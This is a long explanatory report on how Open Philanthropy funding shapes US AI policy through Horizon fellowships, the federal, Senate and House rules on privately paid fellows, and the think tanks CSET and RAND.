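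Each figure is a percentage of people who have finished the fellowship, so current fellows are excluded. "Policy" includes think tanks, so the share working for the government could be far lower than 90%. The 90% figure also covers people who moved into a job after the fellowship, and might include somebody who left that job six months later. Founders Pledge, which recommends Horizon to donors, thought it was too early to judge the effect on careers, although every fellow it interviewed said Horizon had meaningfully affected their decision to enter public service.

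### Who pays for it?

Open Philanthropy spent about $2.9 million on the first class. The money went partly to individual fellows, partly to some of their hosts, and otherwise to running the programme, though the Washington Examiner calls it Horizon's seed funding. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which compiles tax filings, lists $30.1 million in grants to Horizon itself over three years.

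| Year | Grants listed | Main sources |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $6.6 million | Silicon Valley Community Foundation ($6.5 million) |
| 2023 | $12.0 million | Good Ventures ($11.8 million) |
| 2024 | $11.5 million | National Philanthropic Trust ($7.5 million), Vanguard Charitable ($3.4 million) |

Good Ventures, Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation, gave 39% of the total under its own name. About $17.7 million, or 59%, came through organisations that manage donor-advised funds. A donor pays into such a fund and later recommends which charity should get the money, and the public filing names the fund's manager instead of the donor. In 2024 these funds supplied 97% of the listed money.

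The original source of nearly three-fifths of the money is therefore unknown. Tuna and Moskovitz could have given anywhere from 39% to about 98% of the total. Horizon has other donors, including the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund, which Grantable doesn't list, perhaps because its money came through one of these managers. When a reporter asked in 2023 what share of Horizon's funding came from Open Philanthropy, Zwetsloot did not answer. Horizon's written policy is to refuse money from donors who appear to want particular policy outcomes, and fundsforNGOs reports that Horizon takes nothing from governments or companies. Outsiders could check these assurances more easily if they knew who the donors were.

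The yearly amounts are also a poor guide to spending. Horizon spent $4.2 million in 2023, including grants of $240,000 to TechCongress and $150,000 to AAAS. Cause IQ lists $3.9 million in contributions to Horizon for 2023, about a third of the Good Ventures grant listed for that year. Charities often record a large pledge as income before the cash arrives, which may explain the gap.

Money does not seem to limit the programme. Granted AI's *Horizon Institute For Public Service* puts Horizon's assets at $20 million, and salaries and stipends for 35 fellows at the 2026 rates would cost at most $4.7 million a year. Horizon says in its advertisement that staff capacity is the biggest obstacle to expansion.

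### Does Horizon choose people for their views on AI risk?

In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that three senators leading on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Zwetsloot told Politico that Horizon does not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks, and that its fellows disagree about AI's existential dangers. Open Philanthropy also denied such screening.

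Politico contrasted these denials with a Google document that Open Philanthropy had last updated in August 2022. In it, Open Philanthropy said it would consider people who shared its interest in "global catastrophic risks and technology's long-term impacts". It added that it valued "ideological diversity" and did not expect candidates "to share any particular worldview or affiliation".

Open Philanthropy's public call from the same month was more explicit. It listed three things Open Philanthropy would largely be looking for, the first being "sufficient alignment with Open Phil's priorities in AI, biosecurity, and other global risks". The equivalent line in 2021 had referred to its "longtermist interests and priorities", so Open Philanthropy had dropped the philosophical label but still preferred applicants who shared its priorities. Fellows chosen through the 2022 call started work in 2023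 and were probably most of those Politico found in the Senate.

Strictly speaking, the denials and the documents are compatible, because people can share a priority without holding the same beliefs. The line about worldview suggests that Open Philanthropy didn't want a cohort of committed longtermists, but it could welcome socialists and libertarians and still favour those who worried about catastrophes. Zwetsloot's answer was at best incomplete, because readers would not have guessed from it that shared priorities had recently been a selection criterion.

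The documents are weaker evidence about later classes. By October 2023 the language was gone from Horizon's fellowship page, and the 2027 call has nothing like it. Open Philanthropy says it played no active part in screening even at the start, when Horizon's founders ran the scheme as its consultants. That means the people who chose fellows under the old criterion went on to run Horizon. A source close to the institute told the Washington Examiner that fellows hold a wide range of views, and some have published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI. Horizon evidently doesn't apply a strict test of belief, though a few dissenting essays don't establish what most fellows think.

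A class could lean heavily towards concern about AI risk even if Horizon chose fellows by lottery. Suppose that 5% of qualified technologists are very worried about AI risk and that they are ten times as likely as the others to apply (both numbers are invented). They would then make up about 34% of applicants and, on average, the same share of the class. Horizon's advertising makes some self-selection of this kind likely. Effective altruism's main website listed the *2026 Horizon Fellowship* under AI safety and biosecurity, and the advertisement for the 2025 class appeared on LessWrong, a forum where many people fear that AI will cause human extinction. Asking for evidence of interest in AI policy could strengthen the effect, because worried people are more likely to have studied it in their own time.

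Recruiting through state universities and a right-leaning think tank should have the opposite effect. Outsiders can't tell which effect is larger, but Horizon could find out through an anonymous survey of its applicants and fellows, and could publish the results.

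## What rules let private donors pay people who work in government?

Private donors generally may not pay the salaries of people who work for the US government. Section 209 of the federal criminal code forbids agency officials to accept outside pay for their official work, and the House of Representatives has banned private support for its members' official business since 1977. Horizon and similar programmes depend on exceptions, for which federal agencies, the Senate and the House each have their own rules. The public can find out far more about a fellow in the Senate than about one in the House.

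### How an agency borrows someone

An outside organisation can lend staff to an agency under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970. Congress passed the Act so that the federal government could exchange employees with states, local governments and universities for limited periods, and in 1978 it added "other organizations". The U.S. Code's *Government Organization and Employees* defines these to include a nonprofit if one of its main functions is to provide advice, research, education or similar services to governments, or to universities concerned with public management. Such a nonprofit can lend staff whoever its donors are, but ordinary companies don't qualify, so an AI developer could not lend an engineer to the Commerce Department this way.

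The agency decides whether a nonprofit qualifies. eCFR's *Temporary Assignments Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA)* (2006), a federal regulation, requires the nonprofit to submit its articles of incorporation, its bylaws, proof of its tax status and anything else that shows it does the right kind of work. It doesn't require a list of donors. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, certified nonprofits until 1997, when it handed the job to the agencies. According to OPM's *Intergovernment Personnel Act*, a certification is permanent, and other agencies may rely on it without reviewing the documents again.

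The person must have worked for the nonprofit for at least 90 days in a career position. This suits a professor on loan from a university better than a fellow. OPM tells agencies that the agreement should guarantee the person a return to their old job or a similar one. It also says that agencies shouldn't offer permanent posts to people on assignment, and that the scheme isn't a way to change careers. But placement programmes want their fellows to change careers, and a Horizon fellow has no lasting job at Horizon to return to.

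OPM's advice on careers isn't in the regulations, which don't stop a former fellow from applying for an advertised government job. The regulations do include the 90-day requirement, and it isn't obvious when Horizon's trainees would complete 90 days in a career position at Horizon, since they can keep their old jobs during training. Horizon may solve this through its contracts, or agencies may take some fellows under a different legal authority.

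An assignment can last up to two years, and the agency can extend it by up to two more if everyone agrees. After four continuous years, the person must return to the home organisation for at least 12 months. Horizon's two-year maximum fits within these limits.

Before the work starts, the agency, the nonprofit and the fellow sign a written agreement. OPM says it should cover the fellow's job, pay and supervision, the goals of the assignment, what each organisation gains, how they will split the cost, and which conflict-of-interest laws apply. The agency directs the fellow's daily work, but either the agency or the nonprofit can end the assignment at any time, with 30 days' notice if possible. The assignment ends automatically if the fellow stops working for the nonprofit.

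### Who pays, and which ethics laws apply

A person on assignment can either take a temporary federal appointment, paid by the agency, or go on "detail" and stay on the nonprofit's payroll. The U.S. Code lets the agency repay the nonprofit for all, part or none of a detailee's salary. If the nonprofit pays less than the federal rate for the work, the agency owes the detailee the difference.

In practice the government usually pays most of the person's salary. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 53 agreements at the Defense and Energy departments, NASA and the General Services Administration. GAO's *Personnel Mobility Program* (2022) reports that these agencies most often repaid the home organisation for all or most of the salary, and that they repaid it in full in 25 cases. The Energy Department tries to have home organisations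 pay at least 15% of the cost. The law allows a nonprofit to pay the entire salary, but that is unusual compared with the agreements GAO examined, which it did not choose to be representative.

OPM also advises that the organisation that benefits more should pay more of the cost. Read literally, this implies that a nonprofit paying the full cost gets most of the benefit, which would be an odd claim for a public-service charity to make in writing. OPM allows exceptions when an organisation can't afford its share, and an agency with no budget for AI staff might qualify.

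Detailees count as agency employees under the main federal ethics laws, including section 209, which bans outside pay. But under the Act, the home employer is expected to keep paying the salary, so the ban presumably applies to anything extra, such as a bonus from a donor. Other laws restrict political fundraising, the release of confidential information and, after the assignment, contact with the government on someone else's behalf. Energy Department officials told GAO that some candidates had turned down assignments because of the restrictions on what they could do afterwards.

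For a donor-funded fellow, the most important of these laws is section 208. It forbids a detailee to take a substantial part in a matter that would directly and predictably affect their own finances or those of their outside employer. The nonprofit is the employer, so a fellow could not help decide whether it gets a federal contract. But if a donor to the nonprofit owns shares in a chip company, a new export control could change the donor's wealth without affecting the nonprofit's finances, and the donor's interest alone would not trigger section 208. An agency's ethics officials could still object under the general standards of conduct, but they would need to know who the donor was, and neither the certification papers nor the written agreement has to name the donor.

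Some detailees also file a financial disclosure report. The report is public only if the agency has designated the post for public filing and the person will serve for more than 60 days in a year. Others may have to file a confidential report, which is available to ethics officials but not to the public.

As of 9 June 2026, the eCFR showed no amendments to the assignment rules in 2025 or 2026. OPM (2025) revised some guidance under the same Act in March 2025, but that guidance covers how states staff federally funded programmes for people on low incomes.

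### Nobody has a full count

Agencies no longer send their agreements to OPM, and GAO found that OPM could not say how many people were on assignment across the government. The Energy Department told GAO that it had taken in 53 people between fiscal year 2016 and June 2019, but OPM's personnel database showed only one. This was because agencies had to report people on temporary appointments to the database but not people on detail, and every agency GAO examined used details.

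OPM told GAO that it didn't review how agencies used the scheme, partly because its data suggested that agencies rarely used it, but the data left out nearly all participants. GAO recommended that OPM set up a process for collecting accurate numbers. OPM refused, saying that this would burden agencies and might discourage them from using the scheme, and that they already kept good records of their own. GAO replied that OPM could ask for those records from time to time, as GAO had just done.

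OPM accepted GAO's other recommendation, to clarify whether detailees can manage federal staff. It now tells agencies that a detailee may lead a project and assign work but may not rate, reward or discipline federal employees. A privately paid fellow can therefore direct a civil servant's work on a project.

Senator Ted Cruz has since used GAO's finding on the missing records, but GAO was not investigating placement programmes. The four agencies it studied reported 519 incoming assignments over five fiscal years, which was under 1% of their civilian workforce in any year. Of the 22 agreements GAO describes at the Army and at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, 14 were with universities, five with federally funded research centres and three with other nonprofits. GAO also found that the agencies themselves generally kept accurate records, with some gaps at the Defense Department. The study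 is good evidence that nobody in Washington can produce a central list of privately paid detailees, but it doesn't show how many there are. OPM's web page links to a list of organisations with agreements, but the information dates from 2010, twelve years before Horizon existed.

### Does the same Act cover Capitol Hill?

The 1970 Act does not authorize nonprofits to pay fellows in the offices of senators and representatives or on congressional committees, although some press accounts say that it also covers fellows on Capitol Hill.

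The Act allows assignments to a "Federal agency", which it defines as an executive agency, a military department, a court or one of several named bodies. Some of those bodies belong to Congress, including the Library of Congress, the Congressional Budget Office and the Botanic Garden, which may explain the confusion about whether the Act covers Congress. The definition does not include the Senate, the House, or their members' offices and committees. A nonprofit could therefore lend an economist to the Congressional Budget Office under the Act, but not to a Senate committee.

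OPM can add "similar agencies" of the legislative branch to the statutory list, but its regulations repeat the list without adding the Senate or the House. A senator's office also has little in common with listed agencies such as the Botanic Garden. Fellows in Congress depend on rules that the Senate and House have written for themselves.

### The Senate

According to a 2021 guide by the Senate Select Committee on Ethics, a Senate office may take a fellow from an outside programme if the programme is primarily for the fellow's educational benefit rather than for doing the office's official work. The supervising senator decides which purpose is primary.

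This test is awkward for placement programmes because their supporters usually recommend them as a way to give Congress expertise it lacks. A fellow who drafts an AI bill is doing the office's work but also learning how Congress writes laws, and Horizon's mentoring and ten weeks of training strengthen the claim that its programme is educational. Both purposes can be genuine, so the senator has to judge which matters more. The senator also gets a free member of staff, so probably few senators decide that a fellowship fails the test.

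The Senate is stricter about reporting. Under Rule 41 (Senate Manual, *Political Fund Activity; Definitions*), a supervisor must file a report on anyone who works for the office for more than four weeks and is paid for that work from outside the government. People who normally work less than eight hours a week are exempt. The report is Form 41.6, the Senate Select Committee on Ethics' *Supervisor's Report on Individuals Who Perform Senate Services*, which records the fellow's name, office, weekly hours, start date and amount or rate of pay, and the name and address of the "sponsoring service or organization". The first report is due within a week of the fellow completing four weeks' work. Others are due at the end of each quarter and within a week of the fellow's departure, and all of them are public.

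Anyone who works full time for more than 90 days in a year must also agree in writing to follow the Senate's code of conduct. Fellows whose pay, including outside pay, reaches a certain threshold must disclose their personal finances. The threshold was $132,552 in 2021. An ordinary Horizon fellow's salary in the 2027 class, $130,000, is just below even the 2021 threshold, but a senior fellow earning $190,000 would probably have to file a disclosure.

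These rules work only if offices follow them. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, reviewed all 2,014 fellowship forms on public file in April 2016. POGO's *The Insidious (and Totally Legal?) Way That Industry Has Infiltrated Congress* reports that about 27% did not give the source of the fellow's pay and about 24% did not give the amount. Some offices had filed nothing. POGO also checked the Senate's files against a list of former fellows from IEEE-USA, an engineers' association, and found no paperwork for 76% of those who had worked there. The list goes back to 1974, so some old forms may have disappeared. The figures are also ten years old, and offices may have become more careful since.

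POGO was more worried about conflicts of interest. Under the Senate's ethics manual, which POGO quotes, fellows may not work on issues related to the interests of the company or industry that funds them, and offices should avoid even the appearance of a conflict. Yet the contractor that runs Oak Ridge National Laboratory was paying $168,000 a year to a fellow in Senator Lamar Alexander's office while Alexander led a campaign to exempt such laboratories from a law on technology spending. POGO didn't show that the fellow worked on the exemption, but the arrangement still clearly created the appearance of a conflict.

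This rule is harder to apply to a philanthropic sponsor. A nonprofit that wants safer AI is not a company or an industry in the ordinary sense, but its donors may care about a bill as much as a company would. If the rule covered every subject that interests a sponsor, an AI fellowship could not place anyone to work on AI. POGO accepted that expert fellows are valuable and objected most clearly to people working on legislation that would fund their sponsor or its industry.

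### The House

The House starts from a firmer principle. In 1977 a House commission concluded that no private corporation, or anyone else, should pay for the House's official business, and the House adopted what is now Rule 24. A committee soon decided that free labour counts as private support just as money does, since a donated assistant saves an office a salary.

That committee made an exception for fellowships and similar programmes. The House Ethics Committee's *House Ethics Manual* (2022), still in use in August 2026, sets two conditions. The programme must be primarily of educational benefit to the participant, as in the Senate, and it must not give "undue advantage to special interest groups". Members can choose their own fellows but can't raise money for a programme that places people in their offices. The sponsor should be willing to confirm its sponsorship in writing.

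The committee defines a fellow as someone in a mid-career education programme who still gets their usual pay from the employer that sponsors them. Horizon's fellows don't quite fit this definition. An engineer who has left a software company to join Horizon, for example, gets a new salary from a new organisation. But the committee also says that a member may accept help from a "visiting fellow" whose stipend and health insurance come from an educational programme in Washington, so Horizon's fellows seem to be acceptable too.

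The office must not give a fellow duties that would bring "any direct or indirect benefit" to the sponsor, apart from adding to the fellow's own knowledge. In another of the committee's examples, a scientist paid by a drug company may spend a year with the House science committee as long as she doesn't work on legislation that would directly benefit the company. This rule, too, is harder to apply to a charity with a cause than to a company. A nonprofit devoted to better AI policy arguably benefits indirectly from any AI bill it likes. The rule is presumably meant more narrowly, because otherwise few advocacy charities could sponsor anyone.

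Enforcement against fellows is weak. The committee expects them to follow the same standards as House staff, but it concedes that the House technically can't enforce its rules against people who are not its employees. Fellows on an outside salary are not House employees. The committee recommends that offices get their fellows to agree to behave well, and it encourages members to ask for its advice or approval before joining a programme.

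The committee has been tougher on members who take outside help that doesn't come through a programme. In the 1990s it found that a volunteer's routine presence in Newt Gingrich's office broke the ban on private support. Another member admitted to using a former chief of staff as a scheduler and adviser for 18 months after she resigned. The formal structure of a fellowship is therefore very valuable to a donor. Simply paying an assistant to help a representative would probably break Rule 24, but the same assistant could do much the same work as a fellow in an established educational programme.

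The House has nothing like Form 41.6. POGO found in 2016 that no rule required representatives or their fellows to report who was paying the fellows, and that the House clerk collected no such forms. POGO wanted the House to copy the Senate. The 2022 manual still requires only that the sponsor be willing to confirm its role in writing, and a letter to the office is not a public record.

### One nonprofit, three fellows

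Suppose a Washington nonprofit pays three fellows $130,000 each to work on AI. One is on an IPA assignment at the Commerce Department, one works for a senator and one works for a representative. All the money came from one donor, who gave it through a donor-advised fund. This table shows which official records would help a citizen find out who funded each fellow.

| | Commerce Department | Senate office | House office |
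|---|---|---|---|
| **Employer or sponsor** | In the written agreement, which the agency keeps | On Form 41.6, which is public | No public filing |
| **Pay** | In the written agreement | On Form 41.6 | No public filing |
| **Original donor** | No filing required | No filing required | No filing required |

The Senate fellow is the easiest to trace. If the Senate office has filed its reports properly, the citizen can learn from the Office of Public Records that the nonprofit is paying the fellow $130,000 and when the work began. In 2016 the citizen had to visit the Office of Public Records during business hours to see the forms, because they were not online.

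The citizen could request the Commerce Department fellow's agreement under the Freedom of Information Act, but would have to know that the fellow exists, since there is no central list to search. The department might withhold some personal details. If the assignment ended years ago, it may no longer have the agreement, because each agency decides how long to keep these agreements.

The Freedom of Information Act doesn't apply to Congress, so citizens have no right to see the letter that confirms a House fellow's sponsorship. The best sources are informal, such as the fellow's LinkedIn profile or an announcement by the sponsoring nonprofit. Many programmes publicise their fellows, but they choose what to include, and few are likely to mention the salary.

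None of these records identifies the donor. The tax filings name only the manager of the donor-advised fund, as they do for more than half of the grant money listed for Horizon. If the donor had used a private foundation instead, the foundation's own tax return would show the grant. Even then, the citizen could rarely connect the grant to a particular fellow, because a nonprofit with several donors usually pays its fellows from a common pool.

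When two nonprofits are involved in a fellowship, the Senate disclosure form may name only one of them. The American Association for the Advancement of Science helps to place fellows sponsored by other societies, and POGO found that some of those fellows named the association on their Senate forms while others named their sponsor. One IEEE-USA fellow in Senator Jon Tester's office listed only the association. The source of longtermist money can be obscured in a similar way. If any of Horizon's 2023 grant to TechCongress paid for a fellow in the Senate, the office could truthfully have listed TechCongress as the source. A citizen looking for the original donor would first have to discover that Horizon was involved, and might then be able to trace the money only to the manager of a donor-advised fund.

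## How do think tanks carry people and ideas into government?

A donor can reach officials by funding research posts at a think tank, without paying anyone who works in the officials' offices. The researchers spend a few years learning a subject, publishing on it and meeting the officials who handle it. Those officials start to ask them for advice, congressional committees invite them to testify, and a new administration hires some of them. Some of those hired later return to a think tank, knowing what officials need and whom to call.

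Think tanks across the political spectrum work this way. Open Philanthropy used the same route and spent far more on it than on fellowships. Between 2019 and 2021 it awarded about $102 million to CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, which would have funded more than 500 fellows at the average cost of the 2022 fellows.

### A new think tank at Georgetown

Open Philanthropy gave the first $55 million to Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology in January 2019, spread over five years. According to its *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, Open Philanthropy wanted officials to have good advisers before the major decisions about AI arrived. It also thought people in national security often cared too much about keeping a technological lead. A lead doesn't prevent accidents, and a single-minded race for one could make them more likely.

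CSET planned to track technology in countries that interested US policymakers and to write reports with practical options. It also planned to prepare its staff and students for "key roles within the policy community", so moving people into government was an aim from the start.

Open Philanthropy's support depended heavily on the founding director, Jason Matheny, and it wrote that it would need to reconsider if he left. He had worked at Oxford University and the World Bank, according to *Jason Matheny Biography* (2023), and had then directed IARPA, which develops technology for US intelligence agencies. Open Philanthropy believed that he was unusually attentive to the risks of new technology and broadly shared its interest in doing as much good as possible for the money. It had also checked his reputation with people in defence and intelligence.

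Open Philanthropy also worried that CSET might draw attention to AI too early and provoke harmful rules. It made the grant anyway because it thought CSET shared its caution. The worry seems odd given later accusations that Open Philanthropy's grantees were too keen on regulation.

Matheny left for the White House in March 2021, and Open Philanthropy gave CSET more money that August. Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)* records $38.9 million over three years, on top of $8 million in January. CSET announced an increase of $42 million, the figure press accounts usually quote, and expected it to cover the years to 2025. At the time of the announcement, CSET had more than 50 full-time staff and had published over 120 reports, so it could evidently survive without Matheny, its founder.

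### Four people who went to the White House

At least four members of CSET's early staff joined the Biden White House. CSET announced that Matheny would be deputy director for national security at the Office of Science and Technology Policy and coordinate technology policy at the National Security Council. It also announced that Tarun Chhabra, a former senior fellow, would be senior director for technology and national security. The Freeman Spogli Institute's *CISAC Alumni Selected for Senior Roles in New Administration* confirms that the White House chose Chhabra and Michael Sulmeyer, another CSET senior fellow. Ben Buchanan, a Georgetown professor who worked on cybersecurity at CSET, served all four years of the administration and became its special adviser on AI, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ben Buchanan*.

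CSET can't take much of the credit for these careers, though the record is remarkable for a think tank barely two years old. Before CSET existed, Matheny had run an intelligence research agency, Sulmeyer had been a director of cyber policy at the Pentagon, and Buchanan had published a book with Oxford University Press. Four of the seven colleagues of Matheny's whom Open Philanthropy described in 2019 had already worked for the federal government. Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute could also claim some credit, since Sulmeyer and Chhabra are alumni of its honours programme.

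CSET may have done more for them through contacts. Documents the Washington Examiner obtained under the Freedom of Information Act show that Matheny hired Buchanan through an IPA assignment and asked him to help with AI policy. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the government reimbursed the university monthly, according to the Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). Taxpayers therefore bore the cost, whereas Horizon pays its own fellows.

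Buchanan told the newspaper that he had followed every legal and ethics rule and had answered only to President Biden and senior White House staff. He pointed out that President Trump's administration has hired AI experts under the same Act. The newspaper accepts that ties to CSET don't mean CSET's donors dictated anyone's views. Its documents show a former director hiring a former colleague, which is common in Washington, and nothing in them suggests that Open Philanthropy had a say. But Open Philanthropy had funded the institution where the two worked together and had picked its leader partly for his outlook, so it could expect him to bring some of that outlook into government.

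### The money that followed Matheny to RAND

Matheny became president of the RAND Corporation in July 2022. RAND, a much older and larger research organisation than CSET, mostly studies questions that government agencies pay it to answer. Open Philanthropy soon began to give RAND money without specifying questions for it to study.

In April 2023 Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million to spend at Matheny's discretion, citing his work at IARPA, CSET and the White House. He used it to start a technology policy training programme and a research fund. In May Open Philanthropy gave another $10 million for biosecurity, also at his discretion, according to *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* records a further $10.5 million that October, partly for RAND's graduate school and a new centre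 for research on China.

The total for 2023 was therefore $26 million. Press reports from that year often give "more than $15 million", which leaves out the October gift. A later Senate letter gives $16 million, which leaves out the biosecurity funding.

Smaller gifts followed. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research (2024)* lists $2.5 million, and its *RAND Corporation — Technology and Security Policy Center* lists $6 million for one of RAND's AI centres. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* records another $2.5 million in May 2025. These six gifts total $37 million, and there was at least one more, in July 2024.

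A gift that a think tank's president can spend at his discretion is in one way the most independent kind of funding, because the donor does not choose the projects. But a donor who has already chosen the president may not need to choose the projects as well. Open Philanthropy had known Matheny's priorities since at least 2019, and it could stop giving if it disliked how he spent the money.

Its grants to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank that works on defence, were narrower. One in 2020 was specifically for the work of CNAS researcher Paul Scharre. Another, of $101,187 in September 2021, paid for a working group on the risks of military AI, according to Longterm Wiki's *Center for a New American Security — Risks from Militarized AI*. CNAS says it takes no institutional positions on policy and accepts money only for purposes that fit its mission. A project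 grant gives the donor more control over the subject than a discretionary gift does, but it funds a much smaller and shorter piece of work.

### A licensing plan kept off the internet

On 19 April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a RAND information scientist who had worked with Matheny in the White House, emailed several members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations that eBay's founder set up. He attached a detailed proposal for Congress to require licences for work on advanced AI, to "constrain the proliferation" of such systems. He claimed to have shared it with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties. He wrote that it was not a RAND report, and asked the recipients to keep the document and his name off the public internet.

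*How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* revealed the email that October. RAND confirmed its contents and said Alstott had wanted the plan kept private because it wasn't final. That is a common reason to keep a draft private, but this one had already gone to 40 congressional staffers. Critics of licensing argued that it would entrench the largest AI companies, since few others could meet the conditions. Because they hadn't seen the plan, they couldn't respond to its details.

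The plan has only a weak connection to Open Philanthropy's first gift to RAND, although the gift came in the same month as the email. Alstott had a detailed text in circulation by 19 April, so he had probably begun it before the gift could have funded any of the work. RAND's leaders also supported the idea openly. Matheny recommended licensing to the House Science Committee and in the Washington Post the same year.

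Scharre, at CNAS, also supported licensing. A senator who heard the same advice from RAND and CNAS could easily have taken it for two independent opinions without knowing that Open Philanthropy funded both think tanks. Scharre and Alstott may each have reached the conclusion alone, and Open Philanthropy may have funded the think tanks because their researchers already worried about the same things. Even so, agreement between experts is weaker evidence when the same donor has picked them out.

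### RAND and the 2023 executive order

President Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023. Section 4 directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology to develop safety standards. It also required companies building the most powerful models to tell the government about their training, their safety tests, and how they protected the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

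RAND helped with the drafting, though accounts differ on how much. Senator Ted Cruz made the case against RAND in a letter to Matheny, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), which relies heavily on a December 2023 Politico article. According to Cruz, Matheny had openly acknowledged RAND's help, and a spokesperson then described it as initial recommendations for some provisions. Politico had reported a larger role, in which Alstott and others at RAND supplied long written drafts, particularly for Section 4.

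Cruz was a hostile reader, and much of the letter accuses the Biden administration of wanting to censor speech. But RAND accepted that it had contributed, so the dispute is only about how much.

Cruz also argued that the order contained all six recommendations Alstott had made to a Senate subcommittee on 19 September 2023, about six weeks before the signing. This overlap is limited evidence of Alstott's influence, because he may have been telling senators what he had already told the White House, or he may have been repeating ideas that many people in the field shared. Sella Nevo, who directed RAND's Meselson Center for research on biological and technological risks, told VentureBeat that the order's rules on protecting model weights were already among the voluntary commitments the White House had announced months before RAND's report on the subject.

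VentureBeat's *The widening web of effective altruism in AI security* gives a fuller account from Nevo, who said that neither he nor his centre was directly involved in the order or knew it was coming, although their work might have influenced some parts unrelated to security. This is compatible with Politico's report, because Alstott worked elsewhere in RAND.

The episode is the clearest example of how think tanks carry people and ideas into government. Matheny and Alstott had both served in the Biden White House before they went to RAND, and Buchanan still worked at the White House in 2023. Officials who wanted outside help with an AI order could ask recent colleagues. They might not have responded to another research group with equally good ideas.

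### Was RAND independent?

RAND's spokesperson, Jeffrey Hiday, said that strict guidelines prevent any funder from influencing its analysis, and that the money from Open Philanthropy did not affect its advice about AI. Such guidelines can stop a donor from changing a finding, but they do less to limit a donor's influence over which subjects RAND studies and whom it hires. A large gift for AI and biosecurity affects both.

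Nevo gave a different defence, saying that effective altruists had until recently been among the main groups working on AI safety and security, so most people with long experience in the field would have met some of them. He also complained that Politico had made ordinary work sound like a conspiracy, when RAND has advised policymakers for decades. Both points are fair. The first explains why a RAND centre on these risks would employ people from one movement, but officials who consulted the centre were still hearing from a fairly small circle. The report on model weights had five authors, including Matheny, Alstott and Nevo. VentureBeat found that all five had strong connections to effective altruism, and that Open Philanthropy was among the donors who had paid for the report.

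Some of the movement's critics worked at RAND too. Marek Posard, a military sociologist there, argued that effective altruism was a distraction for AI policy, as was its rival, effective accelerationism, whose followers want AI to develop as fast as possible. He told VentureBeat that such philosophies rest on a small group's assumptions when there are "very real problems today". But he defended RAND, saying that it depends on a mixture of disciplines and opinions and that anyone who tried to push an ideology through it would fail.

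Posard's criticism is modest evidence of RAND's independence, because he made it under his own name while RAND's president had long-standing ties to the movement. We can't infer from it whether a junior researcher in one of the donor-funded centres would have felt as free to criticise.

RAND faced a harder question over Matheny's seat on the Long-Term Benefit Trust at Anthropic, the AI company. He became one of the trust's five members in September 2023. The trust can choose and remove some of Anthropic's directors, and will eventually control a majority of the board seats. Hiday said that RAND had reviewed the appointment for conflicts of interest and that Matheny had no financial stake. He left the trust at the end of 2023, although Cruz still described him as a member in his letter nine months later.

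RAND's president was a trustee only briefly, but his term included the weeks when the White House was finishing the order. A trustee without shares doesn't profit from a rule that suits the company, but he has some responsibility for how it is run, and RAND was helping to write rules that would bind it. RAND could have avoided the problem by not letting him join until the order was out.

### How does this differ from placing a fellow?

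| | Think-tank researcher | Fellow in a government office |
|---|---|---|
| **Employer** | Think tank | Usually the placement programme |
| **Who sets the questions** | Think tank, client or donor | Host office |
| **What the public can read** | Reports and testimony, but not private advice | Very little under the fellow's name |
| **Disclosure of funding** | Mostly voluntary | Public form in the Senate, weaker rules elsewhere |

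A fellow has to work on whatever the office needs that week, while a think-tank researcher can spend a year on a subject that no official has asked about. This freedom let CSET publish on the importance of AI chips before most of Washington was interested. The drawback is that officials can ignore research they didn't ask for.

Donors have more say over the questions a think tank studies. They can fund a centre on AI and leave the staff to decide everything else, as CSET's main funder did. The staff then have real freedom within the subject the donor chose. CSET says it has complete discretion over its projects and recommendations, and some of its researchers have concentrated on harms that AI already causes.

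For the public, the great advantage of think tanks is that they publish their work, so a rival can show where a report is wrong. Private advice leaves much less of a record. A researcher who briefs a Senate aide for an hour doesn't have to fill in the form required of a fellow's supervisor. Alstott's proposal reached dozens of congressional staff without appearing on RAND's website.

The same person can also move between the two columns of the table. While Buchanan was on assignment at the White House, Georgetown still employed him, but government officials directed his work. Section 208, the conflict-of-interest law, would have applied to the university's financial interests but not to Open Philanthropy's. Horizon can also place a fellow at a think tank such as CSET or RAND, in which case one donor may fund both the fellow and the think tank.

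### The two institutions in 2026

CSET has outlasted the period the 2021 grant was meant to cover. CSET's *Helen Toner Named Interim Executive Director* announced that Toner would take over from Dewey Murdick in September 2025. Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy before helping found CSET, and had also served on OpenAI's board.

CSET's work now leans heavily towards competition with China. In CSET's *2025 Annual Report* (2026), Toner lists four priorities for the coming year: the American and Chinese technology industries, the use of AI in national security, a project to map scientific research, and the governance of the most advanced AI. Only the last is plainly about the dangers that led Open Philanthropy to fund CSET, although the funder also always wanted analysis of foreign technology. One study examined nearly 3,000 Chinese defence contracts related to AI. CSET reports that the study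 informed congressional oversight of chip exports, and John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, gave the main speech at a conference based partly on it.

Former officials have continued to join CSET. Alan Estevez, once an under secretary of commerce, spoke at a CSET symposium in April 2025 and joined its new advisory board that October. Congress still invites CSET staff to testify. CSET's *Helen Toner* records that Toner testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee in April 2026.

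RAND has merged its two centres on these subjects into one, the Center on AI, Security, and Technology. The new centre studies the security of AI systems, the computing power they need, and biological dangers such as "mirror life", organisms that scientists might one day build from mirror-image molecules. It also runs Canary, a project with METR to test AI models for dangerous abilities. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) put the funding for Canary at about $38 million, of which METR expected about $17 million. The money came through the Audacious Project, a group of donors, so Open Philanthropy was not the only large philanthropic funder of this work.

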